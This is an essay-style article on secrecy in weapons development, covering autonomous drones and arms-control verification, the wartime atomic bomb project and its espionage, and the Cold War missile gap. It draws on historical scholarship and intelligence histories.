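# Secrecy in military weapons development and autonomous lethal weapons

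## What militaries keep secret and what an autonomous weapon is

Military secrecy is the practice of keeping information about a state's weapons, plans and forces from people who might use it against that state. Governments do this mainly through classification, which legally restricts information to people cleared to see it. Many add compartmentalisation, which gives each cleared person only the part of a secret that their job requires. No government hides everything, and armies parade new missiles, brief allies on them and let scientists publish some of the research behind them.

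Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. By September 2026, countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them on their own, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A weapon's autonomy is easy to keep secret because it comes mostly from software.

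### What a state can hide about a weapon

A state can hide that a weapon exists, how it works, how well it performs or how its forces use it. A rival may learn one of these without learning the rest. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) gives several examples from American programmes of the 1980s, which it reconstructs from open and declassified documents.

The US military kept the existence of the F-117, an attack aircraft designed to evade radar, secret. The Air Force declared it ready for service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988. The B-2 bomber was publicly known from October 1981, when the Air Force announced that Northrop would build it, but how it worked was secret. The programme's official priorities ranked security above performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price.

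American officials disguised the performance of an interceptor meant to hit a missile warhead in flight, which was tested four times in 1983 and 1984 in the Homing Overlay Experiment. The first three interceptors missed. For the fourth test, the team illuminated the target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors would find it more easily. Officials then reported a success, which made a defence against long-range missiles seem achievable.

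A military can keep secret how it uses a weapon even after the weapon's existence is known. Investigative journalists reported that in Gaza the Israel Defense Forces used targeting software, which proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Israel denied that AI was selecting targets without human involvement. But *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) notes that the government has released little about how the systems function, so outsiders cannot tell how much the people in the process really decide.

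### Why states hide weapons, and why they show them

Militaries have long kept weapons secret to surprise the enemy, though this reason may be overrated. An army that meets an unknown weapon cannot respond sensibly for a while, but Mahnken concedes that technological surprise has rarely if ever decided a war. Preventing countermeasures is probably a more important reason, at least for weapons that exploit a weakness the enemy could repair if it knew about it. After Serbian air defences shot down an F-117 in 1999, Serbia reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve Russian defences against stealth aircraft.

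Secrecy also slows imitation. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, and the Soviet Union later fielded the Tu-160, which resembles the B-1 and was partly influenced by it.

Governments sometimes keep weapons secret from their own legislators. Members of Congress worried that the Defense Department was using classification to shield the B-2 from their scrutiny, and in June 1986 the Air Force responded with a fact sheet that included the programme's overall cost. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, raises a similar concern about the private firms that now supply military AI. Afina finds some opacity in defence understandable but argues that too much puts the firms beyond democratic control.

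Secrecy can also hurt the army that practises it. In the 1860s the French developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly that they had little chance to work out how best to use it, and it made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

A hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. George Keyworth, science adviser to President Ronald Reagan, said of secret programmes, "There's no deterrence in a black program." The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation after an attack, but did not disclose it for some time, which removed much of its deterrent value. Mahnken also warns that rivals who fail to account for hidden weapons may overestimate their chances and use force when they would otherwise have held back.

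Showing a weapon can also draw a rival into wasteful spending. The Soviet Union built two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, to counter American high-altitude, high-speed aircraft, most of which never entered service. The American bombers that did enter service flew in low, where both weapons were of little use.

Some nuclear-armed states publish how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they have. This is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces mistaken fears but does not prove that a state is keeping its promises. States also share secrets with allies to get help or to fight alongside them, although Marijan finds it unclear how far even allies will open their military AI systems to each other. Science moves faster when researchers can read one another's results, so many scientists who do basic research for the military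 favour open publication, while security officials in the same ministry have the job of preventing it.

Because these interests conflict, a disclosure often has several motives, some of them petty. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, which shocked the programme's managers. One reason for the disclosure was that the programme would soon need budgets too large to conceal. But Brown was also trying, during an election campaign, to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber.

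Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe the choice to reveal or conceal a military capability as one between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. They find that states reveal a secret capability more readily when it is not unique and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Analysts differ about when to reveal a weapon. Mahnken prefers peacetime, arguing that a new weapon is unlikely to override the political motives that drive a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, argues that revealing a weapon during a crisis can sometimes make sense, for instance as a substitute for military action or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

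### One drone with three settings

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. Autonomy depends on many technologies, but primarily on software. For example, suppose a drone has a camera, a radio link, a small computer and an explosive charge, and its software has three settings.

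On the first setting, an operator many kilometres away watches the camera feed, finds a lorry, judges it to be military and orders the drone to dive into it. The autopilot may hold the drone steady and even keep the lorry in the middle of the picture as it dives. The drone is still a remotely controlled weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon for which a human operator orders every attack from a distance.

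On the second setting, the software searches the picture, draws boxes around vehicles that look military and lists the most likely first. The operator reads the list and orders an attack on one of them, or on none. The drone now carries targeting software, but it remains a remotely controlled weapon because a person orders each attack. It meets that definition however carefully the operator decides, whether they approve every box within two seconds or study each one for ten minutes. Targeting software can also run on computers at a headquarters and produce lists for pilots or gunners.

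On the third setting, a commander marks an area on a map, chooses a type of target, sets a time limit and launches the drone. The drone searches the area, compares what it finds with stored patterns, selects a lorry and dives into it without anyone confirming the choice. This is an autonomous weapon, even though people decided much beforehand.

Some existing weapons work roughly this way. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) describes Israel's Harpy, which can circle over an area for several hours and destroy the enemy radars it finds there. Defensive systems are older and more common. The American Phalanx gun, for example, can fire by itself at aircraft and missiles attacking a ship, while a human operator stands by to take over.

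A weapon can also change category in flight. Klare mentions drones programmed to fire without human direction if they lose contact with their controllers. Such a drone takes off as a remotely controlled weapon and becomes an autonomous one when the enemy jams its radio. The wording that states negotiated in Geneva in September 2026 is based on what a system "is capable of", as the chair put it in a United Nations transcript. A drone with the third setting in its software would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while an operator is flying it by hand.

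The drones on all three settings have the same wings, camera and charge, so an observer cannot tell from a photograph or a display at an arms fair which setting is in use. Taking one apart would reveal the setting only if the examiner could read the software, and the owner can replace the software between flights. The F-117, by contrast, had an unusual shape that a camera could eventually record. An army can exhibit an armed drone, export it and advertise its range while keeping secret whether the drone can choose its own targets and whether anyone has ever let it do so.

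### Arms races and the difficulty of checking

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other faster than they otherwise would. Klare saw signs of one in autonomous weapons by 2019. The US Army's 2017 robotics strategy cited enemies' behaviour as a reason to keep adapting, and senior Russian officials were stressing the importance of leading in AI and autonomous weapons. The particular danger, in Klare's view, is that states afraid of falling behind may rush to field these weapons before they know what the weapons can and cannot do.

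In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a war. For example, the United States might build swarms of drones for its own protection that hunt for missile-carrying submarines. Russia and China rely on such submarines to deter a first strike, and Klare warns that they could feel pressure to launch their missiles rather than lose them. Secrecy can make the dilemma worse, because a state that cannot see what weapons its rival has may prefer to overestimate them rather than underestimate them.

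Agreed limits can work if each party is confident that the others respect them. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of this evidence comes from satellites, spies and intercepted messages, which require no permission. Inspections and declared data require the cooperation of the state being examined, and states often refuse it.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes much of this refusal to the transparency-security trade-off: access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help someone attack it. No agreement is possible when one side needs more access than the other can safely grant, however much money an agreement would save both. Between the world wars, Britain resisted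 inspections because it feared revealing its weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which the powers could monitor through espionage.

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military uses. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) looks at how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so verifying an arms control agreement on drones would require close inspection. But drones have so many uses that inspectors in a civilian drone factory could learn about military production well beyond what the agreement covered.

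Vaynman and Volpe surveyed twenty-four weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those with both difficulties. Limits on autonomy would be even harder to verify, because after identifying a drone as military, inspectors would still have to find out which software it runs.

### Four questions about a secret weapon

Anyone studying a secret weapon can ask who knew what, what rivals inferred, what anyone could check, and what disclosure changed. The answers are seldom clear-cut, as in the case of stealth aircraft.

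*Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon's research agency had funded work on an aircraft that could evade radar, so the Soviet Union could have learned of the idea within a year of the first studies. People who knew that such an aircraft existed still did not know what it looked like. In 1986 the model company Testor's released an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the actual stealth fighter, the F-117. American intelligence judged that the Soviets understood the stealth programmes well but that their air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade.

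No treaty limited stealth, so neither side had inspectors and both relied on the press and spies. The Americans' most valuable spy seems to have been Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau. The effect of disclosure is the hardest part to establish. Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8 percent a year, but Mahnken dates the increase from the F-117's deployment, five years before the Pentagon unveiled the aircraft. Press leaks and Brown's 1980 announcement may already have had most of the effect that an official unveiling could have.

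## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb secret before any government did. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might run a power station or, if fast enough, destroy a city.

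### Szilard's embargo

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from the participants' letters and later interviews. Szilard first patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other, but his British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable and scientific secrecy distasteful. After the discovery of fission he tried again at Columbia University in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered remote and Szilard by preparing for it.

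By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists knew that fission releases neutrons, and they estimated about two per fission. Szilard urged the group to keep this secret, and Fermi reluctantly asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers. But a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had just published the basic finding. Fermi thought this left nothing to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction would depend.

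On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the secret could be kept but went along with the plan.

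Joliot-Curie refused a week later. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. They had also read an American news release which wrongly implied that a Washington laboratory had announced their result first. The US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to an American letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

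On 22 April the French published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to the Reich's education ministry and its War Office. Weart found that only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the experiment, though Fermi and Joliot-Curie had both assumed that laboratories everywhere were. The two groups could have kept the number secret for a while, although physicists in Germany, where fission was discovered, would probably have measured it before long.

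### The American review of papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in America continued. In April 1940 the US government's uranium committee declined to impose censorship, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, a machine that sustains a controlled chain reaction. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew this was a sacrifice for a young scientist and proposed a fund to compensate those who gave up publications.

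A lapse in June 1940 led physicists to restrict publication of fission research. Louis Turner at Princeton had just agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Then two Berkeley physicists who had missed the connection with bombs reported the first step of that process in the *Physical Review*. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting largely on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a limited group of researchers.

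Within a few weeks Breit had stopped the publication of sensitive fission research in the United States without any law. His scheme was much like the one that had failed the year before, but Germany was now overrunning France, and few physicists still needed persuading. Breit also needed the cooperation of only a handful of editors, and he promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. The editor of the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024). American officials tried something similar with cryptography in the 1970s, in peacetime and with less success.

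### The graphite measurements

The results that Columbia withheld in 1940 included Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, but absorbs few of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, a rare form of water. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he gave way when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, made the same request.

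In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, repeats the usual account that this error made the Germans drop graphite as a moderator. They then depended on heavy water from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off. Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his own figure for graphite.

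Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this after reworking the wartime data. Bothe placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread. He then calculated the absorption from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ measures how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron, $\sigma_s$ measures how likely it is to scatter one, $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume, and $L$ is the distance the neutrons spread. Bothe took $\sigma_s$ from a 1935 Columbia measurement that was about a fifth too low, so he calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns instead of about 7.7. But Fermi relied on the same measurement.

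Most of the remaining absorption was real. Pure carbon has an absorption cross section of only about 3.2 millibarns, and the rest came from impurities, mainly boron, at about seven parts per million. Bothe had burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and could not account for the missing boron either.

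The Germans soon found the boron, which Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported in April 1941. An Army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, which Germany badly needed for steel, and imports of clean American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. They were able to continue because they had an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and the highest priority in war production.

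Park and colleagues therefore regard the German decision as a reasonable response to shortages. Their argument is strong for 1942, when the Army knew what was wrong with its graphite and could not fix it, but weaker for 1940, when Bothe might have looked for impurities earlier if he had known Fermi's low figure. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. That would not have been enough to build a reactor, so the withheld figure probably mattered less than Weart supposed.

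Germany's research was partly hindered by its own secrecy. The Army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. With that result and a better figure for scattering, he could have calculated an absorption of 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost the same as the 4.9 that the Americans were using. American secrecy also left the British uninformed. They followed the French scientists who had escaped to England in favouring heavy water, and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

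### Flerov and the missing papers

Anyone who read the journals could see that the Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear physics. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and remarked that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked for new American papers on nuclear physics and found none. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

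The letter's effect is uncertain, as a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb points out. Soviet scientists had thought of a bomb without being prompted by the silence. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already urged military work on atomic energy, relying largely on papers published abroad. One such paper, by Rudolf Peierls in Britain, showed how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. Building on it, two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium. Peierls later admitted that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

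Spies' reports had also reached Moscow before Flerov's letter did. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says that a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report in October 1941 which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did not act on it at the time. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin approved a small research project only in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had arrived by another route. Flerov's inference may have helped, but it was one of several warnings.

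### Compartments and spies

The US Army took over American bomb work in the summer of 1942 under the name Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who soon took command, imposed strict compartmentalisation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites. Groves alone knew about the whole project. He even kept Szilard, the first advocate of secrecy, under surveillance, although OSTI's *Leo Szilard* notes that this found nothing.

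Szilard thought that compartments had already delayed the bomb before Groves arrived. At Columbia one group studied fission while another, under Harold Urey, studied how to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. Restrictions introduced in 1940 limited discussion between the two groups. As a result, Szilard complained, nobody there realised that separated uranium would make a bomb small enough to be practical, although they had made the necessary measurements. A few British physicists who were free to discuss both subjects did realise it, and the Americans learned of it from them in 1941. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but the chronology supports him. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, evidently saw the same danger, because he insisted on weekly meetings where his senior scientists could talk freely across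 their specialities.

Besides providing security, secrecy let Groves put hundreds of millions of dollars into untried industrial processes without defending each choice in public. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls this secrecy "a blessing in disguise". The US Air Force later escaped some scrutiny of its stealth bomber in much the same way.

The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan. No German or Japanese spy penetrated the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history by the US Department of Energy. Soviet espionage was far more successful. Security officers caught several Soviet contacts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but missed those at Los Alamos. These included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist and communist who worked in the laboratory's theoretical division; Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist; and David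 Greenglass, an army machinist. None of the three knew that the others were spying. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Compartmentalization was little use against Fuchs, whose job was to understand how the weapon worked. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction, so there were few payments or threats for investigators to trace. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) indicates how hard the security officers were trying. Yet Wellerstein (2015) observes in *Why spy?* that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos by opening letters and tapping telephones. The officers did not know they were failing, and Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes an internal history from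 1944 which states that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information".

### Sharing between allies

Fuchs reached Los Alamos because Britain and the United States had decided to share their research, a practice that had begun with radar. In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard led a British scientific mission to Washington that carried some of the country's most valuable military secrets, without first settling what Britain would get in return. The most important was the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful radio waves of very short wavelength and so makes radar precise and compact enough to fit in an aircraft. Wartime Britain lacked the factories to exploit it fully. The Americans set up a large radar laboratory around the device at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and both countries used the radars it developed.

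Peierls and his fellow refugee Otto Frisch worked at the University of Birmingham, where physicists had developed the magnetron. Their German and Austrian origins kept them out of the university's secret radar research, so they were free to think about uranium. Early in 1940 they worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of separated uranium-235 instead of tonnes of ordinary uranium. A British government committee confirmed the idea in July 1941. Britain showed the committee's report to American scientists that summer, and President Roosevelt approved further work in October.

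Britain and the United States found it harder to share work on the bomb than on radar. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in the autumn of 1941, but the British hesitated because they believed they were ahead. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. Groves and his colleagues saw little to gain from an equal exchange and suspected that Britain wanted information for its postwar nuclear industry. In January 1943 they limited Britain to information it could use in the war, which ended most of the exchange.

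Winston Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange of atomic information at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get. Able British physicists then joined the American laboratories, and Groves relied on Britain to vet them. They included Fuchs, who became Moscow's best source in the project.

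### Racing a rival who was far behind

Groves sent a mission code-named Alsos behind the advancing Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got towards a bomb. In November 1944 its scientists read the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 they found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch in south-west Germany. Holloway cites an estimate that the entire German programme had involved about 1,000 people.

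In February 1942, the German Army decided that uranium research would not affect the war soon enough, gave up on a wartime bomb, and passed the work to the education ministry. Groves took charge of the American project months later. The project went on to spend about $2 billion, with its staff and costs peaking around 1944, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The Allies spent most of that money after Germany, the rival they feared, had stopped seriously pursuing a bomb.

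Secrecy explains much of the Allied effort to build the bomb, but not all of it. The Allies could not see into German laboratories and had good reason to fear them, because German scientists had discovered fission and included some of the best physicists in the world. By early 1944 British intelligence officers doubted that Germany was working on a large scale, but Groves was unwilling to rely on an absence of evidence when a mistake could lose the war. Secrecy explains less well what happened after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 because there was nothing left to deter. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the US government was building the bomb for use against Japan and had begun to think about its effect on the Soviet Union.

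American secrecy may also have kept the Germans from trying harder. They suspected the Allies had a project but knew nothing of its size. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. Heisenberg was in British custody when he heard the news of Hiroshima, and at first he refused to believe it.

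Stalin was much better informed, but he too did not race to build a bomb until the Americans used theirs. Soviet agents reported in advance that the first test would take place in July 1945. In May, however, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were still asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. When President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July that the United States had an unusually destructive weapon, Stalin barely reacted. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, he made the bomb the country's first priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium in East Germany.

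Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping the common danger would lead to cooperation. An American advisory committee later also recommended telling Stalin. Holloway once shared Bohr's view but came to think Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still believes a frank statement at Potsdam would have left less mistrust, since Stalin would have heard only what he already knew.

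### The Smyth Report, the 1946 Act and the Baruch Plan

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a detailed history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves approved it partly to give citizens some basis for debate and partly to restrict scientists to discussing what it contained. The report explained the physics and the general methods of making plutonium and separating uranium, but left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives on which the Nagasaki bomb depended. Soviet publishers soon printed a large Russian edition, but Fuchs and Hall had already told Moscow about implosion.

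Congress made the boundary permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act transferred the project to a civilian commission and created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials. Such information was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if no official had classified it. The Act also ended the exchange of information with Britain under wartime agreements that most members of Congress knew nothing about. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

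The United States and the Soviet Union barely discussed the bomb in the ten months after Hiroshima. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, since reactors for peaceful power could also make plutonium. The authority would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

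The plan is an early case of the transparency-security trade-off. Foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union would have learned how weak the country was after the war and where its industry was. Under the Soviet counter-proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm first and then trust a closed state. But if Holloway is right that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, better inspection terms might not have saved the plan.

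### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not acknowledge the test until Truman announced it three weeks later. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes how an American detection system, ready only just in time, had picked up the explosion. American forecasts of a Soviet bomb had varied widely, and many people in Washington were shocked that it had come so soon, although it was later than Kurchatov's original promise of a bomb by 1947.

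The device was almost a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Under pressure to work quickly, Kurchatov and his chief designer had chosen a design they knew would work. The Department of Energy's history estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months, and FAS (1994) cites estimates of about two years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the time saved. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. The spies also helped less with producing uranium-235 or plutonium, which takes most of the effort in building a bomb. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, which Groves had tried to monopolise. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide discovered in Germany in 1945 saved a year on the first reactor alone, close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage.

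Stolen secrets could also waste time. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that gets its energy from joining light atoms. By 1951 the Americans had found that those ideas did not work and replaced them, but Soviet physicists kept trying to build a bomb based on the old design until early 1954.

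## The missile gap and models of racing on poor information

During the Second World War, the Allies raced against a German bomb project that had already slowed down. In the late 1950s, the United States made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. The "missile gap" was the belief that Soviet intercontinental nuclear missiles would soon far outnumber American ones. American analysts expected the danger to peak in mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four launchers for these missiles at that time.

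### The estimates after Sputnik

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. In October and November the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2, probably on much the same rocket. That December, in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Their evidence from the new test range was four launches, including the two Sputniks. They were estimating what Soviet industry could do if it hurried, and they had chosen 500 arbitrarily as the size of a substantial force.

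Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the agency. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missile, the SS-6. It was powerful and reliable, but it needed enormous support facilities, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union kept testing it, which the Americans took at the time as a sign that the Soviets would soon deploy it widely.

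In November 1958 a panel of outside experts predicted that the Soviet Union would carry out 20 to 30 more missile tests by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. The American intelligence agencies accepted this in their next major estimate, approved in February 1960, but their missile numbers remained high because they calculated them from the likely output of one or two missile factories.

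The table shows how the estimates changed. The first row gives the number of missiles at launch sites, and the others give the number of launchers or of missiles ready on launchers. Most figures come from Parkinson and Potter, but the August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
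|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | none |
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force 185) | 350–450 (Air Force 640) |
| August 1960 | 150 (Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200) | 400 (Army and Navy 200, Air Force 700) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120) | 150–300 (Army and Navy 100–200, Air Force 550) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force about 250) |
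| Actually deployed | 4 | 91 |

Nobody had found a deployed Soviet launch site. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible. This puzzled the CIA's analysts, who estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

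A later review, CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which Howard Stoertz drafted in 1968, describes how analysts arrived at the high figures. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. This was sensible while they could see so little of the Soviet Union, but it meant that failing to find missiles could hardly lower the estimate.

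### CORONA and the revision of September 1961

CORONA was a secret American satellite programme that photographed the Soviet Union and returned the film to Earth in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. President Eisenhower approved it in February 1958. According to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, twelve missions failed and a thirteenth worked but carried no film. The first fully successful mission, launched on 18 August 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory and returned more film than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

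That first film contained no direct evidence about missile deployment, and the early cameras could not distinguish objects much smaller than 40 feet across. Two other sources helped the analysts interpret later film. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet press reported an air crash, but CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a smaller, more practical missile. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the Americans and British, told them the missile gap was a hoax.

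Penkovsky's word was not enough to settle the question. In June 1961 the agencies lowered their estimate to between 50 and 100 launchers, but they could not tell whether the Soviets had few missiles or were hiding them well. Photographs from that June and July helped them decide. Analysts identified two missile complexes and saw that sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so they knew what to look for. They also judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely. Failing to find missiles was therefore real evidence that the Soviets had few, and many of the previously suspected sites turned out to be empty.

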